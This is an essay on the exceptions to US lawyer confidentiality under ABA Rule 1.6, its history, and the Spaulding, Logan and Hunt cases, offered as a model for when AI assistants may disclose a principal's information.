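# The listed exceptions to lawyer confidentiality as a model for AI loyalty

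## The lawyer's duty of confidentiality and its list of exceptions

A lawyer in the United States must keep secret almost everything he or she learns while representing a client. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association of lawyers, writes and revises the standard text for this duty, Rule 1.6 of its Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.6(a) sets out the duty, and Rule 1.6(b) lists seven circumstances in which a lawyer may disclose information without the client's consent. In all other circumstances, the lawyer must stay silent unless the client agrees, even if disclosure would do a lot of good.

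The people who build and regulate AI systems now face a similar problem. An AI assistant works for a principal, the user or business it acts for, and can learn a great deal about that principal's affairs. Some of what it learns will point to harm to someone else. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about when agents who owe loyalty to one person may disclose what they know to others, and the list of exceptions in Rule 1.6(b) is the current result of that debate.

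### What the duty covers and why it exists

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* protects "information relating to the representation of a client". This covers anything that bears on the matter, whether the client tells the lawyer or the lawyer reads it in a file, hears it from a witness or finds it by accident. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V*, it covers even facts that are already in the public record. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, is narrower because it leaves out generally known information, as the UMKC School of Law points out in its teaching notes on the rule.

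Each Model Rule comes with numbered comments that guide its interpretation. Missouri has adopted most of the ABA's comments on confidentiality. Under the version in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Confidentiality of Information* (1985), a lawyer also breaks the duty by giving hints from which a third person could work out the secret. A lawyer may discuss a problem as a hypothetical only if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client. The duty continues after the lawyer stops representing the client.

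Rule 1.6(a) contains two ordinary exceptions, neither of which involves disloyalty. A lawyer may disclose information with the client's informed consent, or when disclosure is a normal part of the work, such as conceding a fact that nobody could properly dispute or discussing the case with a partner in the same firm.

Attorney-client privilege is narrower than the duty of confidentiality, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. The privilege is a rule of evidence that stops a court from forcing a lawyer or client to reveal what they said to each other in confidence. Suppose a client's former business partner tells the lawyer that the client has a hidden bank account. The privilege does not cover the remark, because it was not a communication between lawyer and client, so a court might be able to compel the lawyer to repeat it. But the duty of confidentiality does cover it,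 and the lawyer may not reveal it to anyone until a court orders it.

The ABA justifies this broad duty in its second comment, which the law firm McGuireWoods quotes at length. Secrecy lets clients trust their lawyers enough to speak fully, even about embarrassing or legally damaging things. A lawyer who knows the facts can advise well and, where necessary, talk the client out of wrongdoing. The comment ends by claiming that lawyers know from experience that "almost all clients follow the advice given, and the law is upheld." The Rhode Island Supreme Court (2026), in guidelines for lawyers who use generative AI, quotes a further reason from its state's commentary, that confidentiality "encourages people to seek early legal assistance".

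This argument from consequences holds only if clients know roughly what their lawyers will keep secret and tell them more as a result. The comment gives no figures for either assumption and relies on the experience of lawyers, who have an interest in the answer. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it explains why the duty protects guilty clients as fully as innocent ones, which would otherwise seem perverse. In *People v. Belge* (1975), a New York case that the UMKC notes describe, a client on trial for murder had told his lawyer in confidence where a body lay. Prosecutors charged the lawyer under a public health statute for failing to report the body and to see to its burial. The court dismissed the indictment because the claim of confidentiality outweighed such a minor offence, but it said that a charge of obstructing justice would have been harder to dismiss.

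### The seven exceptions

In the order of Rule 1.6(b), and in plain words, the exceptions are these.

1. A lawyer may reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm, whoever or whatever would cause it.
2. A lawyer may reveal information to stop a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to do substantial financial or property damage, if the client has used or is using the lawyer's services to further it.
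3. If the client used the lawyer's services for such a crime or fraud, the lawyer may also speak in order to prevent, reduce or repair the financial damage.
4. A lawyer may confide in another lawyer to get advice about complying with the professional rules.
5. A lawyer may use client information in a dispute with the client, over an unpaid bill for instance, or to answer accusations about the lawyer's own conduct.
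6. A lawyer may disclose what another law or a court order requires.
7. Lawyers who are changing firms, or firms that are merging, may exchange enough to detect conflicts of interest, provided that the exchange neither compromises the privilege nor harms the client.

Only the first three exceptions exist to protect outsiders from harm. The fourth, fifth and seventh let lawyers run their practices and defend themselves, and critics have long complained that the fifth puts a lawyer's reputation or fee above a client's secret. The list has no exception for a completed violent crime, such as the murder behind *Belge*, once nobody remains in danger, and no catch-all for "other serious harm".

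In 2025 the ABA's ethics committee, which publishes advisory opinions on the Model Rules, gave two somewhat different answers on whether the list of exceptions is closed. Formal Opinion 515, issued in March, concerned lawyers whose own clients rob, defraud or shoot them. None of the seven exceptions plainly covers reporting a stolen wallet to the police, but the committee found an "implicit exception". The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who are victims of clients' crimes can't be expected to stay silent* quotes its reasoning that a lawyer may sometimes "metaphorically take a bullet for the client", but nobody can fairly ask a lawyer whom the client has shot to stay silent. Nine months later, in Formal Opinion 519, the committee considered lawyers who ask a court's permission to drop a client and want to explain why. According to the abstract in *New ABA Formal Ethics Opinion on confidentiality when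 withdrawing from representation* (2025), a lawyer may not reveal protected information to support such a request without the client's informed consent or "an explicit exception".

One can reconcile the two opinions, since the danger of being shot is much more serious than having to file an uninformative motion. But the exception that the committee of lawyers was willing to add without support in the text is one that protects lawyers. Anyone who wants to borrow the idea of a closed list should consider that the people who interpret it may add exceptions that benefit themselves.

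### "May" and "necessary"

The first limit on all seven exceptions is that they are permissive. Under Rule 1.6, a lawyer "may" disclose the information but does not violate the rule by deciding not to. The Missouri comments allow a lawyer making that decision to consider his or her relationship with the client and with the people at risk, any part he or she played in the transaction, and anything that might partly excuse the client's conduct.

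But other rules can turn this permission into a duty. Rule 4.1(b) requires a lawyer to disclose a material fact to an outsider when silence would amount to assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless Rule 1.6 prohibits the disclosure. So if an item in Rule 1.6(b) permits such a disclosure, Rule 4.1(b) requires it. The ABA committee explained this in Formal Opinion 526, of November 2026. *Client insists on lying in loan application?* (Hudson, 2026) relates the opinion's example of a lawyer who assures a lender that a borrower has adequate collateral and then discovers that the collateral does not exist. The lawyer must first urge the borrower to tell the lender the truth. If the borrower refuses, the lawyer must act, usually through a noisy withdrawal, which means resigning and disowning the earlier assurance so that the lender knows something is wrong. Rule 3.3, on honesty towards courts,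 can require disclosure even where Rule 1.6 would forbid it.

The second limit is on how much a lawyer may reveal: only what "the lawyer reasonably believes necessary" for the purpose named in the exception. Where practicable, the lawyer should first try to persuade the client to fix the problem, which may make disclosure unnecessary. If disclosure takes place in a court case, the lawyer should seek protective orders or similar arrangements to restrict the information to those who have to see it. In *Levin v. Ripple Twist Mills* (1976), decided under an earlier code that also used the word "necessary", a federal judge wrote that a lawyer in a court dispute with a former client may not "rummage through every file he has on that particular client" for material to discredit him. The same limit explains why disowning the assurance is generally enough in the loan example, since it warns the lender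 without disclosing the client's file.

### The versions of the rule

The Model Rules take effect in a state only when it adopts them, normally by order of its highest court, and states freely change the text. Missouri lists five exceptions and omits both of the Model Rules' exceptions for fraud. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* explains that Illinois uses "shall" in its exception for death and bodily harm, which makes disclosure mandatory.

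The ABA published its first national code, the Canons of Professional Ethics, in 1908. Canon 37, added later, covered confidences and let a lawyer respond when "falsely" accused by a client; the ABA removed that word in 1937. The Model Code of Professional Responsibility replaced the Canons in 1969 and, broadly, forbade disclosures that would disadvantage the client. The Model Rules of 1983 made the duty much wider and listed only two exceptions. A lawyer could disclose information to prevent a client's crime likely to cause imminent death or substantial bodily harm, or for the lawyer's own claims and self-defence. In 1991 the ABA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, voted down an exception for frauds in which the client had used the lawyer's services.

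The list then grew from two exceptions to seven in under thirty years. The 2002 revision rewrote the exception for death and bodily harm and added exceptions for legal advice and for other law and court orders. In 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the delegates accepted the two fraud exceptions. The exception for conflicts of interest followed in 2012. The Global Legal Post reported that Massachusetts and Colorado already had something similar by then.

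### Rules, standards and the question about AI

Legal writers distinguish rules from standards. A rule defines in advance what counts as a violation. If the speed limit is 65, a driver doing 70 has broken it, however empty the road. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves that to be judged on the facts of each case. Rules are easy to learn and apply, but they work badly in cases their drafters did not foresee. A standard handles unusual cases better, but nobody knows for certain beforehand how a court or disciplinary board will apply it.

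Rule 1.6(b) combines rules with judgement. Its categories work as rules, so a lawyer who believes that a disclosure would spare a family years of grief has no exception to invoke, however strong the belief. Within the categories, though, nearly every important term calls for judgement, including "substantial", "necessary", "reasonably certain" and "reasonably believes". Under the ABA's sixth comment, harm is "reasonably certain" if someone will suffer it imminently, or if there is a present and substantial threat that someone will suffer it later unless the lawyer acts. The comment's example, which the Oregon State Bar quotes in its guidance, is a client who has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may warn the authorities if the water poses "a present and substantial risk" of grave illness to anyone who drinks it. The comment gives no figure for a substantial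 risk, so two careful lawyers with the same laboratory report could reach different conclusions.

The history of this exception shows why the drafters accepted less definite wording. The 1983 version was closer to a pure rule, since it required a crime by the client and an imminent harm. The UMKC notes, written while that version was in force, include a question about a client who has planted a bomb. If the client still has to detonate it, the lawyer can speak in order to prevent a crime. If the bomb is on a timer, the client has nothing left to do, so on a literal reading the lawyer has no future criminal act to prevent. The imminence requirement also caused problems. FindLaw's *Debate over an ABA legal ethics rule underscores lawyers' competing obligations* describes a hypothetical company that lets plutonium seep towards groundwater and will do nothing about it. The deaths might be years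 off, so under the old text its lawyer had to keep quiet. The ABA fixed both problems by dropping the crime and imminence requirements and requiring only that the harm be reasonably certain, which made the exception more sensible but less definite.

The case for applying a list of exceptions to AI starts from the reason for the lawyer's duty. Opposing lawyers each take their own client's side, whether or not the client deserves it. This is justified because everyone does better under a system that lets each person have somebody on their side. The loyalty should therefore give way when keeping it would defeat the system's purposes. But if each agent decides during the job when to make an exception, clients cannot rely on any of them and stop confiding in them. A published list can avoid this problem because a public or professional body settles the exceptions beforehand, anyone can read them,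 and the agent only has to judge whether the facts fit.

A short public list of exceptions may not be enough to govern confidentiality for an AI system that works for a user or a company. The lawyers' list depends on things outside its text, including a licence that the lawyer can lose and colleagues whom the lawyer can consult in confidence. It also assumes that whoever hears the secret decides whether to disclose it. That assumption often fails with AI, because the provider, the company that runs the system, may also be able to read the conversation. The Rhode Island Supreme Court advises lawyers to study an AI tool's terms of use before they enter any client information, to find out what the tool stores and who else could get access to it. A list that governed only what the assistant may disclose would leave the provider free to decide what it discloses.

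## A hidden aneurysm: Spaulding v. Zimmerman and the exception for death or bodily harm

The first exception in Rule 1.6(b), for death and substantial bodily harm, now applies even when the client did nothing to cause the danger. Before the ABA rewrote it in 2002, it covered only the client's own crimes. Law teachers often illustrate what the older wording left out with Spaulding v. Zimmerman, a Minnesota lawsuit over a car crash. The defence lawyers knew that the young man suing their clients might die of an injury he was unaware of, and they did not tell him.

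### The crash and the settlement

Cramton and Knowles (1998), in *Professional Secrecy and Its Exceptions*, reconstructed the case from the court record, a newspaper report and interviews. Just before sundown on 24 August 1956, two cars collided at a country crossroads in Brandon, Minnesota. John Zimmerman, 19, was driving his father, his brother and three employees of the family's road construction business home from work. Florian Ledermann, 15, was driving his family to the county fair. The crash killed Zimmerman's brother and Ledermann's twelve-year-old sister, and seriously injured nine of the other ten people. David Spaulding, a 20-year-old employee in Zimmerman's car, had a crushed chest, a severe concussion and broken collarbones.

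Spaulding's father sued on his behalf. Three doctors examined Spaulding for his side, and one of them X-rayed his chest and reported that his heart and aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, were normal. The defence then sent him to its own neurologist, Hewitt Hannah. On 26 February 1957, about a week before the trial, Hannah wrote to Zimmerman's lawyers that Spaulding had an aneurysm, a bulge in the aorta. Justice Gallagher's opinion in *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962) quotes Hannah's warning that it "might rupture with further dilatation and this would cause his death". Hannah could not tell whether the crash had caused the aneurysm. The Ledermanns' lawyers learned of the report before settlement talks began.

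Nobody on the defence side told Spaulding, his family or his doctors about the aneurysm. His lawyer, Richard Roberts, was at the start of his career and never asked for Hannah's report, although the court rules entitled him to a copy on request. Roberts later swore that he had taken the defence's silence to mean that Hannah had found nothing new. On 5 March the two sides settled Spaulding's claim for $6,500. Spaulding was under 21, then the age of majority, so a court had to approve the deal. Roberts's petition listed only the injuries he knew about, and the defence lawyers, who received a copy, did not correct it. The judge approved the settlement on 8 May, sixteen days before Spaulding's twenty-first birthday.

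Early in 1959 the army reserve required Spaulding to have a check-up. His family doctor found the aneurysm, then saw the start of it in X-rays taken shortly after the crash. A surgeon operated that March. Spaulding survived but permanently lost most of his voice, which Cramton and Knowles blame on the delay in treatment.

### Why the court reopened the settlement

Spaulding asked the court to cancel the settlement. He first argued that both sides had been mistaken about his injuries, a standard reason for undoing a contract. The defence lawyers responded with Hannah's report, which proved they had known the truth all along. His fraud claim also failed, because nobody on the defence side had made a false statement about his condition.

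The trial judge, Walter Rogosheske, found that the defence lawyers had acted in good faith and that no rule had required them to disclose the aneurysm during the negotiations, when the two sides were adversaries. But once the sides had agreed on a sum, he reasoned, they were no longer adversaries and were in effect jointly asking the court to approve it. The defence lawyers had let the court do so without knowing about the aneurysm. In his view they had taken "a calculated risk that the settlement would be final", and he set the settlement aside.

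The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld this decision in August 1962. Gallagher wrote that a court may cancel a minor's settlement if one side knew of a separate injury and knew that the court and the other side did not. About the lawyers' own duties, he said only that "no canon of ethics or legal obligation may have required them" to tell Spaulding or the court. Spaulding won because of his age; Rogosheske wrote that if he had not been a minor, the court would have been justified in leaving him to whatever claims he had against his own doctor and lawyer. After the appeal, Spaulding received a second, larger settlement, but Cramton and Knowles could not discover the amount.

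The judges had reasons to avoid the ethical question. Rogosheske told Cramton and Knowles that he had not wanted to embarrass a friend who was a senior partner of one of the defence lawyers. Robert Gislason, who argued Spaulding's side of the appeal, remembered that as he stood up, a judge told him there was no need to comment on other attorneys' ethics.

### Who decided to stay silent

Cramton and Knowles found that the clients probably had no part in deciding whether to tell Spaulding about his aneurysm, though teachers usually present the case as a conflict between a client's secret and a stranger's life. Surviving members of both the Zimmerman and Ledermann families said they had not known about the aneurysm. At least one insurer heard of Hannah's report, but the record does not show that anyone seriously asked the insurers what to do. Cramton and Knowles concluded that the defence lawyers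 most likely made the decision largely on their own.

Some of this evidence is forty-year-old memories from people who would not want to have known. But it fits the way insurance cases worked at the time. The insurers chose the lawyers, paid them and sent them more business. The claims from the crash totalled about $40,000, which was within the policy limits, so the drivers had little of their own money at stake. Defence lawyers in such cases tended to treat the insurer as the only client that mattered, and spoke to the driver mainly to learn the facts of the accident.

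If the families' account is right, the lawyers failed their clients before any exception to confidentiality came into question. A client can always consent to disclosure, and Cramton and Knowles make the reasonable guess that John Zimmerman probably would have. Spaulding worked for his family, Zimmerman had been driving him home, and the crash had just killed Zimmerman's brother. Cramton and Knowles complain that lawyers habitually assume their clients are selfish and act on that assumption without checking it. They cite a study by Marvin Mindes, which found that clients mostly wanted a caring, helpful lawyer, while lawyers believed that clients wanted a trickster. An AI assistant would make the same mistake if it guessed what its user wanted to keep secret when it could have asked.

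### The same facts under the old and new wordings

Suppose the lawyers had asked their clients for permission to tell Spaulding about his aneurysm, and the clients had refused. The Canons in force in 1957 allowed a lawyer to reveal a client's announced intention to commit a crime and to answer a client's accusation, but neither exception applied. Cramton and Knowles conclude that the rules probably prohibited the lawyers from telling him, which is considerably worse than the situation Gallagher described, in which nothing required them to.

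The 1983 Model Rules would not have helped Spaulding. They allowed a lawyer to reveal confidential information "to prevent the client from committing a criminal act" that the lawyer believed was "likely to result in imminent death or substantial bodily harm". The danger to Spaulding came from a damaged artery, not from anything Zimmerman was about to do, and keeping quiet about another person's illness was not a crime. Drivers have a legal duty to help people injured in an accident, but Cramton and Knowles doubt that it extends beyond the scene.

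The word "imminent" might not have ruled out disclosure. Spaulding lived with the aneurysm for two years, which suggests that his death was not imminent. But Gallagher described Hannah's report as indicating "the imminent danger of death", so a lawyer could at least have argued that it was. A lawyer could not have argued that there was a "criminal act", so the 1983 text would have required silence even if Hannah had predicted a rupture within the hour.

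In 1998 Cramton and Knowles proposed replacing the exception with one that let a lawyer speak "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". They took "reasonably certain" from a draft of the Restatement, and the ABA adopted the same wording. Its House of Delegates voted for the change in August 2001, as FindLaw reported that week. It approved all the revised rules in 2002, according to the Colorado Supreme Court Standing Committee's *Report and Recommendations Concerning the American Bar Association Ethics 2000 Model Rules* (2005). Some states kept the older requirement of a criminal act. California's rule still included it when Zipser, Brown and colleagues reviewed the rule in *Drafting Team Report and Recommendation* (2015).

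Under the 2002 wording, Zimmerman's lawyer may tell Spaulding even if Zimmerman objects. The Restatement gives a closely matching illustration, in which a defence lawyer learns from a consulting doctor that the plaintiff has a life-threatening condition that the plaintiff does not know about and that surgery can repair. The lawyer may tell the plaintiff. Minnesota's own rule now has the new wording too (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information*).

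The answer for Spaulding changed because the new text no longer requires a criminal act by the client. Dropping "imminent" mattered more in cases of slow poisoning, such as the plutonium spill in FindLaw's hypothetical. In one respect the new text is stricter, because "reasonably certain" sounds like a higher probability than "likely". Hannah had written only that the aneurysm "might" rupture. If "reasonably certain" had its everyday meaning, the lawyers might still have had to keep quiet, so the answer depends largely on how the official comment defines the phrase.

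### The exception, element by element

Spaulding's case falls under the second half of the comment's definition of "reasonably certain" harm, a "present and substantial threat" of later harm. The injury need not be imminent as long as the threat already exists.

In the comment's example of toxic waste in a town's water supply, it may be years before anyone falls ill, and the lawyer cannot name a single person who will. The 1983 text would have excluded the case on two grounds, since the client committed no crime (the discharge was an accident) and the illnesses are not imminent. Under the present text, neither fact matters. The threat counts as present if drinking the water now is dangerous enough, even if the disease would only appear later. The lawyer may then tell the authorities if this is necessary to remove the threat or "reduce the number of victims", so a warning still qualifies if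 it comes too late for some of the residents.

At the other end of the scale, the Restatement describes a manufacturer that unknowingly used a component with a slight statistical chance of seriously injuring a user, and only in a highly unlikely combination of circumstances. Its lawyer may not warn the public. Most real hazards lie between the poisoned reservoir and the faulty component. Flatt argues in *Disclosing the Danger* that many states' versions of the exception could permit or even require lawyers to disclose their clients' greenhouse gas emissions. This argument seems weaker on necessity than on certainty, because climate change certainly injures people, but it is hard to see how one lawyer's disclosure about one company would measurably reduce the number of victims.

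The exception covers only death and substantial bodily harm. The loss of Spaulding's voice would surely qualify, but losing his savings or being imprisoned would not. Cramton and Knowles had proposed a separate exception for imprisonment.

The current exception applies no matter who causes the harm, even if no one does. To test the old rules, Cramton and Knowles imagined a client whose husband is furious about a lawsuit and plans to kill the opposing lawyer. The client disapproves but will not let her own lawyer warn anyone. Under the 1983 text, her lawyer had to stay silent, but could have spoken if the client had been planning the murder herself. This difference is hard to justify morally.

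They took another of their tests from a California ethics opinion. The owner of an office building learns from an engineer that it will probably collapse in even a modest earthquake, the kind that strikes the area about every six years. He decides that rebuilding would cost too much. Here an earthquake would cause the deaths, and the client only knows about the danger and does nothing. The 2002 wording clearly covers the husband. It very probably covers the building too, since the weakness already exists and only the date of the earthquake is unknown.

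A lawyer may reveal only what is necessary to prevent the harm. In this case, one sentence advising Spaulding to have a doctor look at his aorta would have been enough. The defence lawyers would not have had to hand over their file or concede that the crash had caused the aneurysm, since Hannah himself did not know whether it had. The disclosure would still have cost the insurers money, because a plaintiff with a damaged aorta has a bigger claim, but the exception allows a lawyer to impose that cost on a client.

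Cramton and Knowles also consider warnings that may not work. William Hodes, another writer on legal ethics, had argued that a lawyer should disclose only if the disclosure was likely to save the person. They reject this as too strict, because a warning can be necessary to prevent a death without being sufficient. But they also imagine that Hannah had found an inoperable, terminal condition. Telling Spaulding could not have prevented his death, so disclosure would not have been "necessary" to prevent it. They think there is still a moral case for telling him, since a dying man has reasons to want to know, but the wording they proposed, which the ABA now uses, does not seem to allow it.

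### The arguments over the change

Critics of the 2002 wording mainly made the usual case for secrecy. They said that without it, people would put off seeing a lawyer and break laws they would otherwise have obeyed. Each disclosure might save someone, but in their view the exception as a whole would do more damage than it prevented. Nobody would notice that damage, because people who never spoke to a lawyer would not appear in a case like Spaulding's.

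Supporters replied that people and businesses need lawyers too much to stay away. FindLaw also reported their argument that the exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so worried clients can look for a lawyer who puts loyalty first. This second argument is an awkward defence of the change, because the owner of the dangerous building is the sort of client who would seek out a silent lawyer. If he found one, his tenants would be no safer than before.

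Cramton and Knowles had better arguments. Lawyers had long been able to disclose information in self-defence, and in most states to prevent a client's crime, and there was no evidence that this had made clients less frank. They also cited Fred Zacharias's survey of lawyers and clients in New York, in which neither group knew the rules well. Both groups thought lawyers could disclose information in several situations where the rules prohibited it, including ones like Spaulding's. Few of the clients said that allowing such disclosures would make them less likely to use a lawyer. If clients already believe the exception exists, adding it to the rules should not deter many of them.

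However, this survey also weakens the case for confidentiality in general. If clients don't know what the rules say, the precise wording can't be what makes them talk. And people who tell a researcher that they would still hire a lawyer may behave differently when they have poisoned a river. Cramton and Knowles admit that there is little solid evidence either way, and Michael Dorf, who wrote the FindLaw article, thought that data would change few minds in the debate. Given that uncertainty, it seems right to give more weight to a probable death than to a speculative loss of candour, and Cramton and Knowles reach roughly the same conclusion.

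They also pointed out that the profession already let lawyers reveal secrets to collect an unpaid fee, which made it hard to argue that saving a stranger's life was not reason enough.

Another argument for the exception concerns the lawyers themselves. Richard Pemberton had been in practice only months when he defended the silence before the Minnesota Supreme Court, a job he believed he was given because his senior partner found it distasteful. In a letter nearly twenty years after the decision, he wrote that he would now like to think he would have disclosed the aneurysm "as an act of humanity", whatever the law required. Cramton and Knowles hoped that they and most other lawyers would do the same, but objected to a rule that made people risk their careers to behave decently. Clients also cannot rely on a rule in an extreme case if many lawyers would break it then. A list of exceptions that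 is too short therefore gives clients less security than it appears to, and a client learns whether his lawyer would break the rule only after the secret is out.

### What the wording leaves to judgement

The new text would not have guaranteed that anyone told Spaulding, because the exception does not require disclosure. Zimmerman's lawyers could stay silent today in most states, though not in Illinois or North Dakota. The North Dakota Courts write in their comment on the toxic waste that the lawyer "must" reveal it.

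Deciding whether the exception applies can be just as hard. In 2017 an Illinois lawyer asked the state bar association about a client who was addicted to heroin and other opioids and also took cocaine, marijuana and methadone. The police had arrested the client for drug possession. He appeared severely impaired at court hearings, where he let the lawyer do the talking, and he kept violating his bond conditions because he could not stop using heroin. The lawyer wanted to know whether he had to tell the judge to save the client's own life.

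ISBA's *Disclosure of client confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death* (2017) concluded that addiction alone did not permit disclosure. Death or serious injury was possible, but too remote in time and too uncertain to be a present and substantial threat. A history of suicide attempts, or a believable threat of self-harm, might change that conclusion. The opinion referred the lawyer to a separate rule that lets lawyers get help for clients who cannot make sound decisions.

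It also listed the factors lawyers should consider under the Restatement. Three concern the danger: how likely the harm is, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the victims are unaware of it or are relying on the lawyer. The other two are the lawyer's past dealings with the client and how badly disclosure would hurt the client. These two have no bearing on whether a death is reasonably certain, and considering them brings back some of the weighing of interests that a list of exceptions is meant to settle in advance.

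The comparison with Spaulding is uncomfortable because a heroin user who also takes methadone and cocaine may be in as much danger as a man whose aneurysm "might" rupture, and the opinion does not estimate the odds. The better explanation for the different answers is that Spaulding did not know he was ill and an operation could cure him. The client in Illinois presumably knew that heroin was dangerous, and telling the judge might have put him in jail without ending his addiction. His lawyer had no discretion either, because Illinois required disclosure if the threat was substantial enough and prohibited it if the threat fell just short.

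## An innocent man in prison: the Alton Logan case and harms missing from the list

The exception for death and bodily harm would now let a lawyer warn a stranger about a dangerous aneurysm, but it does not mention a stranger serving a life sentence for a crime the lawyer's client committed. Alton Logan spent about 26 years locked up for such a crime. Two Chicago public defenders, Dale Coventry and Jamie Kunz, knew almost from the start that he was innocent.

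### The confession and the locked box

On 11 January 1982, a gunman killed a security guard named Lloyd Wickliffe during a robbery at a McDonald's in Chicago. About a month later the police arrested Logan on a tip, and three eyewitnesses identified him. The police charged him along with Edgar Hope, who had been carrying a gun stolen from a second guard. According to Moliterno's *Rectifying Wrongful Convictions*, Hope told his own lawyer that he had never seen Logan before their arrests and that the other robber was Andrew Wilson. The police had just arrested Wilson for murdering two police officers, and Coventry and Kunz were defending him. Hope's lawyer passed the information on to Kunz.

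The two lawyers went to the jail and asked Wilson whether it was true. He said yes and then giggled, Coventry told CBS News in *26-Year Secret Kept Innocent Man In Prison* (2008). The police had also found a shotgun at a place where Wilson sometimes stayed, and they linked it to shells from the McDonald's. But witnesses had described only two gunmen, the police had already charged two men, and nobody followed the lead.

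On 17 March 1982 the lawyers drew up an affidavit stating that they had learned "through privileged sources" that Logan was "in fact not responsible for that shooting" and that another person was. It did not name Wilson. Kunz later explained that they wanted proof that they had not made the story up, in case they were ever free to talk. They sealed the affidavit in a metal box, which Coventry kept in his bedroom. They also persuaded Wilson to let them reveal his confession after he died.

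A jury convicted Logan and then had to decide whether he should be executed. Coventry went to court to watch. Ten jurors voted for death and two against, so Logan received a life sentence.

Both lawyers say they would have acted to stop an execution, though they never settled on how. Kunz said he would have been prepared to lose his license and that disclosure would have been "an ethical lapse", but Coventry told CBS News that the canons of ethics did allow a lawyer to prevent a death. Kunz was probably right that disclosure would have broken the rules of 1982. Neither could really justify drawing the line at execution. Kunz said he could not explain why it made the difference, and Logan thought a life sentence was a death sentence too.

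Wilson died in prison in November 2007. Coventry and Kunz took out the affidavit and called Logan's lawyer, Harold Winston. On 11 January 2008, 26 years after the shooting, Judge James Schreier ruled that they could disclose what Wilson had told them. In April he set aside the conviction and released Logan on bond, and in September the state dropped the charges. Besides the confession, the new evidence included two eyewitnesses Winston had found, who swore that Logan was not the killer.

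### Why no exception applied

Wilson told his lawyers about the McDonald's murder while they were defending him, so the duty of confidentiality covered what he said. He said it in confidence, so attorney-client privilege covered it too. The lawyers could disclose it only with his consent or under one of the exceptions.

Today's list is longer than the one in force in 1982, but most of its exceptions would not have helped Logan. The two fraud exceptions concern financial harm from a crime in which the client used the lawyer's services, and Wilson had not used a lawyer's services to rob the McDonald's. The exception for legal advice would have let Coventry and Kunz describe the problem to another lawyer, but not to Logan or a judge. The self-defense exception would not have applied because nobody had accused them of anything. No law or court order required them to speak, and neither was changing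 firms.

The remaining exception, for death and bodily harm, covered only a client's future crimes before 2002. Wilson's crime was over, and it is not a crime for a murderer to keep quiet while another man goes to prison. Moliterno concludes that a lawyer in this position had to stay silent even if the state was about to execute the innocent man. In 1989 the American Law Institute, the body that writes the Restatement, debated an illustration with roughly those facts. Some members found the answer morally intolerable, while others thought it stated the law correctly. One professor told them that the illustration offered "more clarity than we really need", and they then voted 164 to 65 to delete it.

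Since 2002 the exception has not required a crime, so it can cover an execution, but an execution may not count as a "reasonably certain" death until very late. Miller (2008) reports in *Ordeal by Innocence* that the few commentators on the question thought a lawyer could speak only once the prisoner had exhausted his appeals and had an execution date. The average wait between sentence and execution was over twelve years. On this reading, Coventry and Kunz might have had to stay silent for a decade even if two more jurors had voted for death.

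Miller argues that prison itself counts as "substantial bodily harm" for a prisoner serving life. He cites a national study in which 27% of inmates suffered a violent attack, not counting rape, and another that put the rate of hepatitis C in prison at nine to ten times the rate outside. He also points out that lawyers may already reveal confidences based on uncertain predictions. In a survey of New Jersey lawyers, 67 had believed that a client was going to do something likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and 52 of them had at least one client who never did it. The Restatement supports Miller's conclusion, because its definition of serious bodily harm includes the consequences of "imprisonment for a substantial period".

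Miller's reading still doesn't fit the words "reasonably certain" well, because most inmates in the national study did not suffer an attack. If prison counts as bodily harm, the exception would also cover guilty prisoners, since its wording isn't limited to the innocent. Moliterno favours the same reading but admits that it is unwieldy, because a lawyer would have to assess the danger case by case, from a few weeks in a local jail to decades in a violent prison. The New York City Bar Association, in its *Proposed Amendment to Rule of Professional Conduct 1.6* (2010), took no position on the reading but thought lawyers would still be afraid to rely on it because it was controversial.

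### Lee Wayne Hunt and the lawyer who spoke

Coventry and Kunz could eventually speak because Wilson had consented. Staples Hughes, a public defender in North Carolina, had no such permission. His client, Jerry Cashwell, had confessed to him that he acted alone in murdering Roland and Lisa Matthews, a couple from the Fayetteville area. In 1986 the state convicted Cashwell and a second man, Lee Wayne Hunt, of the murders. Hughes kept the confession secret until after Cashwell killed himself in prison in 2002.

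The next year, North Carolina's supreme court held in a poisoning case that a judge could force a lawyer to testify about a dead client's confidences. Hughes decided to testify after that ruling, according to the ABA Journal's *PD Faces Ethics Complaint for Telling of Dead Client’s Confession*. At a 2007 hearing on Hunt's request for a new trial, the judge warned Hughes that he would report him to the state bar, but Hughes testified anyway. The judge refused to consider the evidence, wrote that Hughes had committed professional misconduct, and denied Hunt a new trial. The state bar dismissed the complaint against Hughes in a confidential decision in January 2008. Hunt lost his appeals and died a prisoner in February 2019, aged 59, the Associated Press reported in *Confession failed to free NC man, who has died as a prisoner* (2019).

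Hughes's disclosure seems to have hurt no one. Monroe Freedman, an expert on legal ethics, thought Hughes probably no longer had to keep Cashwell's secret if nobody could sue the estate and no survivors still believed Cashwell was innocent. Hughes said the estate consisted of "a pair of shower shoes and two paperback books". Wilson, by contrast, was alive for almost all of Logan's imprisonment, and Kunz feared that disclosure would expose Wilson to another death penalty case.

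Hunt's case also shows why a new exception to confidentiality may not free anyone, because privilege can keep the evidence out of court even if the professional rules let a lawyer speak. The New York City Bar Association describes an Arizona case, *State v. Macumber*, in which two lawyers had an informal ethics opinion allowing them to disclose a client's confidences, but the court held their evidence inadmissible. In *Morales v. Portuondo* (2001), by contrast, a federal judge in New York admitted a lawyer's privileged account of a dead client's confession because excluding it would have been fundamentally unfair, and two men who had served thirteen years for murder went free.

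Coventry said he stayed silent partly because of the problem of admissibility. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because the police already had the shotgun and the shells, and even an inadmissible tip might have led them to re-examine that evidence.

### States that added wrongful imprisonment

The ABA had considered this harm before Logan's arrest. In 1979 the commission drafting the Model Rules proposed requiring lawyers to disclose information to stop a client's act that would "result in the wrongful detention or incarceration of a person". The draft caused an outcry, and the commission dropped those words. The rule might not have helped Logan anyway, since Wilson's silence was arguably not an "act".

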